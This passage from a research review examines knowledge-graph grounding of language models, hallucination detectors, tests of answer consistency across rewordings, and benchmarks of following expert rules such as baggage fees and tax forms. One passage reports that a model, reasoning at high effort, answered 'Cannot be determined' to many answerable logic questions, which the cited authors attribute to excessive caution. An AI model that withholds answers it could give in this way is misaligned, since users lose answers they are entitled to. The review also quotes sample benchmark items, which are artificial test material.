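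They began with MedQA, the medical exam questions, and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. They then invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have met in training, and put facts about them in a new graph. A third graph mixed 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented ones. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models:

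| Questions | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, with PrimeKG | 71.3–92.7% | 72.7–92.0% |
| Invented facts only | 21.3–23.3% | 98.7–100% |
| Mixed graph, textbook facts | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed graph, invented facts | 22.5–32.5% | 100% |

On MedQA, no model gained or lost more than 1.4 points with the agent. A simpler method, which added triples near the question's entities without writing a query, changed scores by at most 3.4 points. Both changes are within the margin of error. In an early trial on eight questions, weak models gained 25 points with the graph and strong ones lost 12.5, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

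Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that facts from public graphs are redundant because models already know them. The MedQA result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The agent's queries returned results for 82 percent of the questions, but those results may not have included the facts needed to answer them. An exam question often describes a patient at length and asks for the best next step, which may not be in PrimeKG.

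The mixed graph is a cleaner test, but its result was almost inevitable, because a model that already scores 100 percent can't improve, and without the retrieved facts, a model's answers about an imaginary drug can be right only by chance. Most real questions fall between these extremes, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they did not test facts that a model has only partly learned.

Their test of real new drugs shows how hard it is to find facts that models don't know. They asked models which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. Without the graph, the models were still right about 84 percent of the time, because drug names follow conventions, such as the ending "-penem", which suggests an antibiotic. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, which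 the models picked in only 1 of 12 attempts. With the graph, the agent answered correctly.

Supplying facts the models didn't know helped equally whether the facts came as text or as a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote 40 more invented facts into ordinary text and asked 80 questions about them. The models got 20 percent right without the text and 100 percent with the relevant passage in the prompt. Extracting the facts into a graph also gave 100 percent. The graph saved money on repeated questions, because the system needed a language model only once per fact and could then look the answer up. Both researchers have samyama.ai email addresses and tested a database called samyama-graph, so they have an apparent interest in that saving, though not in their negative result on public data.

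The study also reports scores on HealthBench, which grades written answers to health questions against criteria from physicians. GPT-5.2 scored 46.5 on the full benchmark and 90.9 on Consensus, a subset with only criteria on which physicians largely agree. The benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 47 and 82. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru use these figures to argue that a score of 88 in an earlier *Nature Medicine* study must refer to the Consensus subset. None of these answers used a graph, so the scores don't show whether grounding helps.

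### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

If plain text can supply the same facts, a graph is worth building only if it finds them more reliably. Han and colleagues compared the main designs on the same documents and had the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, write the answers. One passage is enough to answer most questions in Natural Questions, whereas those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG need several. The last column covers the MultiHop-RAG questions that the documents can't answer, where the model should say so.

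| Retrieved material | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| Passages found with HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |

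The best graph methods led by about three points on multi-hop questions and trailed slightly on simple ones. They helped most with questions about the order of events, where local search raised accuracy from 31 to 51 percent. But every method except triples alone made the model more likely to answer when it should have declined. With global search, it declined only 19 percent of the unanswerable questions, perhaps because a broad summary nearly always contains something that sounds relevant.

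Triples alone did badly because the extracted graphs were incomplete: only about 66 percent of the correct answers to HotpotQA and Natural Questions appeared in them as entities. A better model can build a better graph. When Han and colleagues built the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B to write the answers, local search's score on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2 to 75.1 percent, but its score on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7 to 81.1 percent.

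Fan and colleagues report a much larger advantage for graphs. The best of five graph methods beat text retrieval by an average of 27 points on three sets of multi-hop questions, but by only half a point on simpler questions. Letting the model search repeatedly reduced the multi-hop lead to 26.6 points. However, text retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph methods searched only the passages supplied with the questions, which contain far less irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, the graph's lead was 28 points, compared with 3 in Han and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different models and scores, but much of the difference between their results probably comes from the smaller collection.

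Xiang and colleagues wrote questions from the guidelines of a US network of cancer centers, which should suit a graph because they link symptoms, drugs and outcomes. They used a structured map of the evidence to write the questions, which should also have favored graphs if anything. On questions about single facts, plain text retrieval scored 64.7 percent, HippoRAG2 66.3 and GraphRAG 38.6. On questions that required combining facts, the scores were 58.6, 62.0 and 47.0, in the same order. GraphRAG retrieved only 38 percent of the evidence needed for the single-fact questions, compared with 88 percent for text retrieval. It did better on old novels, beating text retrieval by 8 points on the harder questions.

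GraphRAG also came last on all three datasets in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026). *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) compares several graph methods with BM25, a decades-old keyword search method, on documents that mix text and images. The graph methods did not consistently do better and often took longer. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives more support for graphs. It introduces a system that, much like HippoRAG2, uses the graph to find passages and answers from the original text. It finds that searches without a graph give worse answers but use fewer resources, so they may be more practical when resources are limited.

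*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compares nine arrangements of text search, graphs and agents, and finds that answers did not improve in proportion to how much material the system retrieved.

Some of the early enthusiasm for GraphRAG came from a weaker test, in which a language model reads two answers to a broad question and picks the better one. *TRIAGE* points out that this test does not check whether the system retrieved the facts it needed. Han and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers could reverse the verdict. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order than GPT-4o but still affected. In both orders, the judge rated text retrieval more comprehensive than global search and global search more diverse.

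Han and colleagues put the results of text retrieval and local search into the same prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, this beat the better of the two methods alone by 6.4 percent on MultiHop-RAG. Sending each question to whichever method suited its type gained only 1.1 percent, but took less computation because the system ran just one search per question.

### Errors that remain with the facts in the prompt

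A model can have the right triples in its prompt and still give the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a question about a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. According to the triples, PLS Inc sponsors MarketMakers, and MarketMakers is a business conference. The model chose another event, Dealmakers Expo, because "it sounds like a business-focused event".

Annotators checked answers from Think-on-Graph, Readi and a third method, StructGPT, on three sets of questions. On average, 29.65 percent of the answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the facts or the retrieved triples, or had no support in either. In some cases the search may have missed the triple that the model needed, so this figure does not measure misreading alone.

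Zhu and colleagues built a detector for such errors, LUCID, which uses the model's attention. As a model writes each token, it gives numerical weights to the earlier tokens, and these determine how much it draws on each one. It does this in many layers, each with several parallel "heads". For an entity *e*, LUCID averages the weights in layer *l* and head *h*:

$$\alpha_{e,l,h}=\frac{1}{|T_e|\,|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{t\in T_e}\alpha_{a,t,l,h}$$

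Here *A* is the set of tokens in the final answer, and *Tₑ* is the set of tokens that spell the entity's name in the prompt. LUCID does the same for relations and also measures how similar each relation is to the question. A small neural network passes these numbers along the links of the retrieved graph and estimates the probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

Given one answer with a hallucination and one without, LUCID ranks them correctly about 78 percent of the time, averaged over the nine combinations of method and question set. Its yes-or-no verdicts are right about 73 percent of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 70 percent it would get by never flagging a hallucination, given the average hallucination rate.

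The ranking is still useful for deciding which answers to redo. In one test with Think-on-Graph, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 67.3 percent of the WebQSP questions correctly at no charge, and Qwen3-235B answered 74.3 percent correctly for $64. Using the larger model to redo only the answers that LUCID flagged as suspicious gave 73.2 percent for $27. Redoing the same share of answers, chosen at random, would have given roughly 70 percent.

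LUCID needs access to a model's attention weights, which companies don't normally provide for their commercial models. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses only the question, the retrieved graph and the answer. In its main tests, the answering model could name only entities in the retrieved graph, so every wrong answer was a real entity. KG-Guard marks the entities mentioned in the question and those proposed as answers, and adds a node for the question itself. A small network then passes information along the links and classifies each proposed answer as right or wrong.

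KG-Guard's F1 for finding wrong answers was 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on Complex WebQuestions and 84.3 on PUGG, a Polish dataset. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 65.9, 83.5 and 83.5. The small margins on the last two datasets understate how well KG-Guard detects wrong answers, because F1 is high for calling every answer wrong when most of them are. On PUGG, a measure that covers all possible alarm thresholds gave KG-Guard 90.0, compared with 71.6 for calling every answer wrong. GPT-5-mini, asked to judge the WebQSP answers, was usually right when it flagged one as wrong but caught only 45 percent of the wrong answers.

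Sawczyn and colleagues then told the answering model which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, up to five times. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 43 to 60 percent on WebQSP, with similar gains on the other two datasets. Most of the gain came in the first round. The main results compare only the answers before and after this process, so some of the gain may come from having another try.

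Both detectors learn from answers already marked right or wrong, and Sawczyn and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and retrieval method. The repair process also cannot recover an answer that the search never found, because the model rereads the same part of the graph each time.

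## Tests of whether answers stay the same across phrasings and related questions

Accuracy scores each question separately, so it doesn't show whether a patient who asks about Advil gets the same advice as one who asks about ibuprofen. Researchers test this consistency by repeating a question word for word, rewording it, or asking other questions whose answers logically depend on its answer. These tests need to stay separate. Unless researchers also repeat the original wording, they can mistake chance variation for an effect of rewording, as may have happened in CREST's experiment with GPT-3.5.

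### Repeating a question

If a model answers the same question *n* times, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of answers that match:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]$$

The bracket equals 1 when answers *i* and *j* are the same and 0 otherwise. If a model is asked three times whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and answers no, no and yes, only one of the three pairs matches, so agreement is 33 percent. A stricter measure counts a question only if all the answers match, so it would not count this one.

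A language model's answers can vary slightly between runs even when it always takes the most likely token. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a rerun of small open models on 6,596 wordings of math problems with that setting. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the results changed between right and wrong because the software that runs the models isn't fully deterministic.

Answers can vary more on longer tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models analyzed each sample of simulated financial data three times and decided each time whether it showed a predictable pattern. On data with no real pattern, all three decisions matched for 80 percent of samples with Opus, 85 percent with Sol, 70 percent with Terra and 45 percent with Qwen3-32B. When the data contained a faint pattern, Qwen3-32B's decisions matched for only 15 percent of samples.

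Total scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' overall scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points across five runs. But a model's total also stays the same if it corrects ten wrong answers and gets ten other questions wrong that it previously got right.

### Rewording a question

The agreement formula also works for different wordings of one question, but it ignores whether the answers are right. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore sort pairs of answers into both right (*R*), both wrong (*D*) and exactly one right (*U*). For yes-or-no questions,

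$$\text{agreement}=R+D,\qquad \text{average accuracy}=R+\tfrac{U}{2}$$

Here is a small made-up set:

| Question | Right answer | First wording | Second wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen an anti-inflammatory drug? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both right |
| Is warfarin an anticoagulant? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both right |
| Is ibuprofen an antibiotic? | No | Yes | Yes | Both wrong |
| Is warfarin an antibiotic? | No | No | Yes | One right |

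*R* is 50 percent, and *D* and *U* are 25 percent each. Agreement is therefore 75 percent and average accuracy is 62.5 percent, although the model was right both times on only half the questions.

In Jiang and Zhai's own test, a model reads statements about a line of 4 to 1,024 people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must say whether one person is in front of another. The reworded version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, gave the same answer 93.7 percent of the time when the prompt was simply repeated and 85.7 percent when it was reworded, so more than two fifths of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. Word choice mattered a great deal for some models. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent when the statements used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind".

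Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's agreement on lines of up to 1,024 people from 79.2 percent to 99.4 percent at high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, however, agreement was higher at low effort even though accuracy was lower. At low effort, GPT-5.4 agreed with itself on 82.5 percent of the pairs but was right on only 64.5 percent of the original wordings and 53 percent of the others. At high effort, it agreed with itself on 67 percent of the pairs and was right on 94 percent of the original wordings and 65 percent of the others. Jiang and Zhai's correction for chance implies that at low effort, the model gave the same reply to about nine in ten prompts, whatever the question.

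### Asking questions with linked answers

A model can also contradict itself across different questions. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, measure this with rules of the form "if this is true, that must be true". They count the rules whose condition the model accepts, then find the share of those whose conclusion it rejects:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{\text{violated rules}}{\text{applicable rules}}$$

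SNOMED CT's hierarchy supplies such rules. Every cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor is a cyclooxygenase inhibitor, every cyclooxygenase inhibitor is a drug, and every drug is a substance. If a model accepts that ibuprofen is a cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitor, a drug and a substance, but denies that it is a cyclooxygenase inhibitor, it breaks the first rule and obeys the third. The second rule doesn't apply because the model rejects its condition. The model has broken one of the two rules that apply, so its consistency is 1 − 1/2, or 50 percent. A model that denied all four statements would break none of these rules, so Kassner and colleagues added rules in the other direction to discourage blanket denial.

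Contradictions can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. If a model answers that Mia was born before Ben, Ben before Cara and Cara before Mia, at least one answer is wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) represents such answers as arrows and counts the fewest that must be reversed to remove every loop, which is one in this example.

Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, show how a graph can generate linked questions automatically. They took a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata and used a program to put its entries into templates. The triple "surgeon, is a, medical specialist" and its neighbors yield several kinds of questions:

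- The same fact in four forms, such as "Is a surgeon a type of medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?" Every answer should be yes.
- The fact reversed, as in "Is every medical specialist a surgeon?", where the answer should be no.
- Two unrelated entries, as in "Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist?", where it should also be no.
- A chain of classes. An orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon, who is a surgeon, so the model should also accept that an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon.
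- An inherited property. If a surgeon's field is surgery, so is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon's.

The program made 119 clusters of questions. A cluster counted as inconsistent if a model got only some of its questions right. Nine open models, now several generations old, were inconsistent on between 9 and 41 percent of the clusters. They rarely got a whole cluster wrong, so they usually contained some knowledge of the underlying fact but didn't apply it every time.

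Uceda-Sosa and colleagues then turned missed questions into statements, such as "every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon", and added these to the prompt. The range fell to between 5 and 14 percent. The added statements came close to supplying the answers, so the large gain is less surprising than the contradictions that remained. On a simpler hierarchy of loans, some models did worse with added context. Mistral 7B's share of inconsistent clusters rose from 1.2 to 6.7 percent, though the researchers caution that the differences may be due to chance.

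They also wrote ten scenarios, each with a workplace policy and 14 questions about which specialists it affects. Each model got between 13.6 and 65.7 percent of the 140 answers wrong, and gave both right and wrong answers in four to ten of the scenarios. Mixtral, one of the best models, made all 19 of its mistakes in four scenarios. Random mistakes would have been spread across about nine, so it seems to have misunderstood particular policies.

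Some of the questions were unclear. One policy allows only pediatric surgeons to perform surgery on patients under 18, and the question asks whether every pediatrician may "treat or operate on" such patients. If a pediatrician may treat them but not operate on them, either yes or no is a reasonable answer. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues added the graph context only to the clusters, not to the scenarios, so their study doesn't show whether that context helps a model apply a policy.

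Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, built tests from larger graphs, including Freebase and Wikidata. For each fact, a model should accept either the statement or its negation, but not both. It should accept "*p* and *q*" only if it accepts each separately. Llama 2 7B passed the negation test 3 percent of the time, and 77 percent when the prompt included facts from the graph. Random guessing would pass half the time, so at 3 percent the model nearly always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the larger Llama 2 70B also did this, answering both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not.

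Newer models do much better but are still not perfectly consistent. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 basic logic questions and four variations of each. One variation uses the contrapositive, which replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with the equivalent "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others add negations or use the passive voice. These tests come from templates, not a graph, so the results aren't directly comparable with older results.

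| Model, April 2026 | Basic question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The passive voice caused almost no problems, which suggests that these models handle simple grammatical changes well. They did worse on stacked negations such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", which few people would ask.

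Gu and Chen's "family consistency" is the share of families with all five answers right, so it also measures accuracy. A model with five wrong but compatible answers would count as inconsistent. This matters for GPT-5.4 at high effort, which improved on nested negations but answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some". All 119 answers were marked wrong, and the model's family consistency on the 250 questions fell from 92 to 20 percent. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution.

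### Making answers agree

One way to remove contradictions is to collect a model's answers and change the ones that fit worst with the rest. BeliefBank did this with 2,612 rules, most of which Kassner and colleagues derived from triples in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. For instance, "dog, has a, tail" became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Changing an answer adds a penalty based on the model's confidence in it, breaking a rule adds that rule's penalty, and a solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total.

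Suppose a model classifies ibuprofen as an anti-inflammatory drug with confidence 0.9 and as an antibiotic with confidence 0.6, and a rule with a penalty of 1 forbids accepting both. The penalty is 1 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for dropping the first, and 0.6 for dropping the second, so the solver drops "antibiotic". If the model's confidence had been higher for "antibiotic" than for "anti-inflammatory", the solver would have dropped the true statement instead, and the result would have been just as consistent.

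Kassner and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 simple facts about animals and plants, using Macaw, a small question-answering model. The solver raised consistency from 72.5 to 96 percent and the F1 score for accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8. Accuracy improved because most of Macaw's mistakes were false claims that it labeled true, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and these contradicted many true claims. But the solver also made some right answers wrong. For example, Macaw correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but the solver changed this to true based on the combined evidence of Macaw's answers that rats catch mice and have tails.

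ConCoRD, from *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), avoids the work of writing rules by using a second model to estimate whether pairs of candidate answers support or contradict each other. It then selects the most compatible set. It needs no retraining, but a mistake by the second model can rule out a good answer.

Both methods need a solver whenever the system answers. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neurosymbolic Integration* (2025) calls this a limitation and trains the model on facts together with logical constraints. In an earlier version, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a model given incomplete facts learned new ones while staying consistent with its existing knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on logically linked facts from graphs,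 and average consistency rose from 74 to 88 percent.

### When rewording changes what the system retrieves

Retrieval adds another place where wording can matter, because two versions of a question may bring different material into the prompt. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures the overlap between the sets of passages *A* and *B* that two wordings retrieve:

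$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two wordings of a question each retrieve five passages and three are the same, they retrieve seven different passages in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 43 percent. Across six sets of questions, the average overlap was between 27 and 52 percent.

The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B the same passages for every wording, to separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of wording on the model. A language model judged whether the answers agreed. The table shows the results for four of the sets, along with those from a training method that rewards the model for giving similar answers to different wordings and, on these sets, for being right:

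| Questions | Overlap of passages | Agreement | Agreement with the same passages | Agreement after training | Exactly right, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 56 → 77% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 37 → 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 28 → 39% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 8 → 23% |

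Using the same retrieved passages for every wording of a question removed about half of the disagreement between answers on TriviaQA and a quarter on HotpotQA. The rest arose even though the model was reading the same passages. Training raised agreement slightly above the level reached with shared passages, even though passages were again retrieved separately for each wording.

Some systems also decide whether to search. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people reword 600 questions, producing two new versions of each. In the worst case, at least one of the two versions changed whether the system searched on 55 percent of the questions. Spelling errors harmed answers the most. On one set of multi-hop questions, they lowered the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. However, the misspellings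 were severe. Many people would also struggle to read one example, "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Larger models were more accurate but not correspondingly more stable.

Rewording can also complicate comparisons between systems. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested a search system on reworded questions about a scientific data platform. GPT-5.5 scored 77, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 and the search system scored 66, reversing the order in the main comparison. But the reworded questions came from a group that the main comparison left out, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new wordings, so the rewording may not have caused the reversal.

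Jang et al. and the Capital One team retrieved Wikipedia passages, not triples from a graph. Retrieving from a graph could work better, as long as the program matches "Advil" and "ibuprofen" to the same entry.

### Why a graph does not settle the matter

With formal queries, the model has to translate each wording correctly. GPT-5.1's queries returned the right result 91 percent of the time in Sarabadani and colleagues' tests. If errors on two wordings are independent, the chance that both translations succeed is

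$$0.91\times0.91\approx0.83$$

If each wording of a question has a 91 percent success rate and errors are independent, the chance that five wordings all succeed is 62 percent. Real errors may not be independent, since a hard question tends to be hard in any wording. For two wordings, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 82 percent, if the errors never coincide, to 91 percent, if they always do.

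Jiang and Zhai's results suggest that treating errors on two wordings of a question as independent can be a good approximation. In their test about people standing in line, GPT-5 answered 94.1 percent of the original wordings and 87.1 percent of the others correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get both wordings right 82 percent of the time, and it did so 83.6 percent of the time.

Even perfectly consistent answers can be wrong. After the training for consistency, Llama 3.1 8B gave matching answers to 92.7 percent of pairs of wordings on MuSiQue when the passages were the same, but its replies contained the right answer for only 25 percent of the original questions. The same can happen with a graph. If a model translates every wording of the question about Germany's diplomatic relations into the query without an arrow, every user will get the same wrong number.

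## Tests of whether models follow written expert rules

The simplest way to give a model expert rules is to paste them into the prompt, as an airline might do with its fee policy or a hospital with its treatment guidelines. But nothing forces the model to follow them, and a mistake can be costly. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong guidance.

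### Baggage fees, basketball contracts and tax forms

RuleArena contains 95 real rules and 816 problems in three fields. In the airline problems, a model works out what a passenger owes for a ticket and checked bags under American Airlines' policy. In the basketball problems, it reads a list of trades and signings, decides whether any breaks NBA rules, and if so names the offending team and transaction. In the tax problems, it fills in US income tax forms for an invented taxpayer. The prompt includes the field's rules, which can run to 20,000 tokens.

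One passenger's bag measures 36 by 14 by 14 inches and weighs 98 pounds. Its dimensions add up to 64 inches, which is over the size limit and incurs a $30 fee. Its weight incurs a $200 fee. The policy charges only the higher fee, so the surcharge is $200, but a model added the two fees and charged $230.

The first scores were low. This table gives the share of problems that three of the six models answered correctly in 2024, without a worked example in the prompt:

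| Model | Airline, easiest | Airline, hardest | NBA, easiest | NBA, hardest | Tax, easiest | Tax, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 1% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 54% | 21% | 44% | 24% | 72% | 19% |

Newer models do much better on the tax problems. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, tested three of them on all 300. GPT-6 Luna got 241 right, or 80 percent, compared with an average of 40 percent for o1-preview.

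Some of the remaining errors were in the benchmark. One line of the tax form requires the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, and the program that computed the reference answers omitted this step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and arrived at a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Correcting the program changed 27 reference answers and raised GPT-6 Luna's score to 261, or 87 percent.

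Xiao and Cai also found faults in eight other benchmarks. The scorer for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. With both faults fixed, it accepted between 87 and 91 of the 96 answers from each of the three models, up from 8 or 9 for the same answers. A low score on a test of rule-following may therefore reflect faults in the test more than the model's ability.

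Current models can apply written rules almost perfectly when the rules are few and the case is fully specified. Xiao and Cai asked three models how much of a married couple's property creditors could still claim under federal bankruptcy exemptions, and all three answered all 69 cases correctly. But when the prompt also included the benchmark's precomputed amounts, some of which were too low for this version of the task, Claude Haiku 5.5 got only 50 right.

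### How models go wrong

Zhou and colleagues describe three common errors. The first is missing a rule, such as the $230 surcharge. Models most often missed rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as the charges for oversized bags.

The second error is applying a similar but wrong rule. The NBA limits each team's total payroll but allows exceptions. One team's payroll was $140 million, just under the limit of $140.6 million, so it could use an exception that allowed a first-year salary of about $8 million. The model instead used the exception for teams above the limit, which allowed $12.8 million. The third error is arithmetic. A model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. The rest of that step in its tax calculation was correct, but the final answer was wrong.

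Irrelevant rules also caused mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues added tax forms that contained only zeros, accuracy fell sharply, whereas the same amount of meaningless text made little difference. This is a reason to retrieve only the relevant rules instead of pasting in the whole rule book, but retrieval becomes harder as the rule book grows. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into standing rules for a coding agent. As its library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it found fell from 93 to 80 percent, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 85 to 70 percent.

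Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, made the selection of rules part of the test. Their 240 tasks cover six fields, including tax, public procurement and the PostgreSQL database system. An agent gets the original rule documents along with files about the case, such as salary records and a spreadsheet of the days a taxpayer spent in the country. Of 11 models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 55.3 out of 100. GPT-6 Luna scored 34.4, so its result on RuleArena's tax problems is probably not the best that current models can do. (RuleTrek multiplies a right answer by a grade for its reasoning, so the share of right answers is somewhat higher than the score. The test also left out the newest Claude and Gemini models.)

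In another version of the test, Yuan and colleagues replaced the documents with an expert-verified graph of exactly the rules each task needed. This is close to an ideal grounding layer, yet GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only to 60.4.

That is surprising, because Yuan and colleagues found that the first decisive error in 55 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures was a wrong choice of rules. Supplying the right rules should have prevented many of these failures. Perhaps a model that starts with the right rules often makes a different mistake later. In one game task, a protective ward disappears the first time it is triggered. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but treated the ward as still active, and its answer was wrong.

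Small errors add up when a task needs many rules, just as they do when a conclusion depends on many facts. In RuleTrek, the models' average score fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. If a model got each rule right 91.5 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every rule right on 77 percent of three-rule tasks and 29 percent of 14-rule tasks. A constant error rate per rule could therefore explain most of the fall. But some fields are also much harder than others, even when they need a similar number of rules. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86 on the tax tasks, which needed 12 rules on average, and 25 on the PostgreSQL tasks, which needed 14.

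### Customer service and cancer guidelines

RuleArena gives the model the whole case at the start. *τ-bench* (2024) tests rule-following during a conversation, with the model acting as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. Partway through, the customer might say "Yes, I also want to cancel another flight", and the agent must work out whether the policy allows it. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor called τ²-bench adds telephone support, where the customer can also use tools.

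*Counsel* (2026), which uses the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, reports that at the end a program compares the database with the state it should be in and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. This check is objective, but it can miss a broken rule that leaves no trace in the database. For example, an agent that cancels the right order without first verifying the customer's identity could still leave the records correct.

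Xiao and Cai showed a similar problem in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. In one task, an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The scorer gave full credit to replies that had the right totals but wrongly stated whether the budget covered the cost.

Researchers often run each τ²-bench task several times. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and its attempts are independent,

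$$\text{Pass@4}=1-0.2^4\approx 99.8\%,\qquad \text{Pass\^{}4}=0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

Pass^k is the relevant measure for a company that needs every customer with the same request to get the right treatment.

Clinical guidelines often take the form of decision trees. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 55 trees for 17 types of cancer from the NCCN, a US network of cancer centers. Language models wrote short patient cases, and 7,747 multiple-choice questions remained after a quality filter. The right answer to each is the recommendation the tree leads to. Li and colleagues tested 25 models and found that even those specialized in medicine often did poorly.

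HL7 International's rule for warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs could be drawn as a small tree of this kind, with the first split based on whether the drug is diclofenac gel. For a patient who uses the gel, the correct answer is "no special precautions". A multiple-choice test would mark that answer correct even if the model chose it because it wrongly classified diclofenac as something other than an anti-inflammatory drug.

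*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) notes this limitation of MedGUIDE and also uses a dataset called MEGA-CDP. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases and requires the path through the tree as well as the conclusion. A third dataset, LungCURE, uses clinicians' decisions as the correct answers. Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so a model could follow the guideline perfectly and still lose points.

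### Moving the rules into code

One way to prevent arithmetic errors is to have the model write a program that does the calculations. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the airline problems, with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 32 to 44 percent on the easiest problems and from 16 to 33 percent on the middle level. It still made mistakes because it had to turn the policy into code again for every passenger and could leave out a rule each time.

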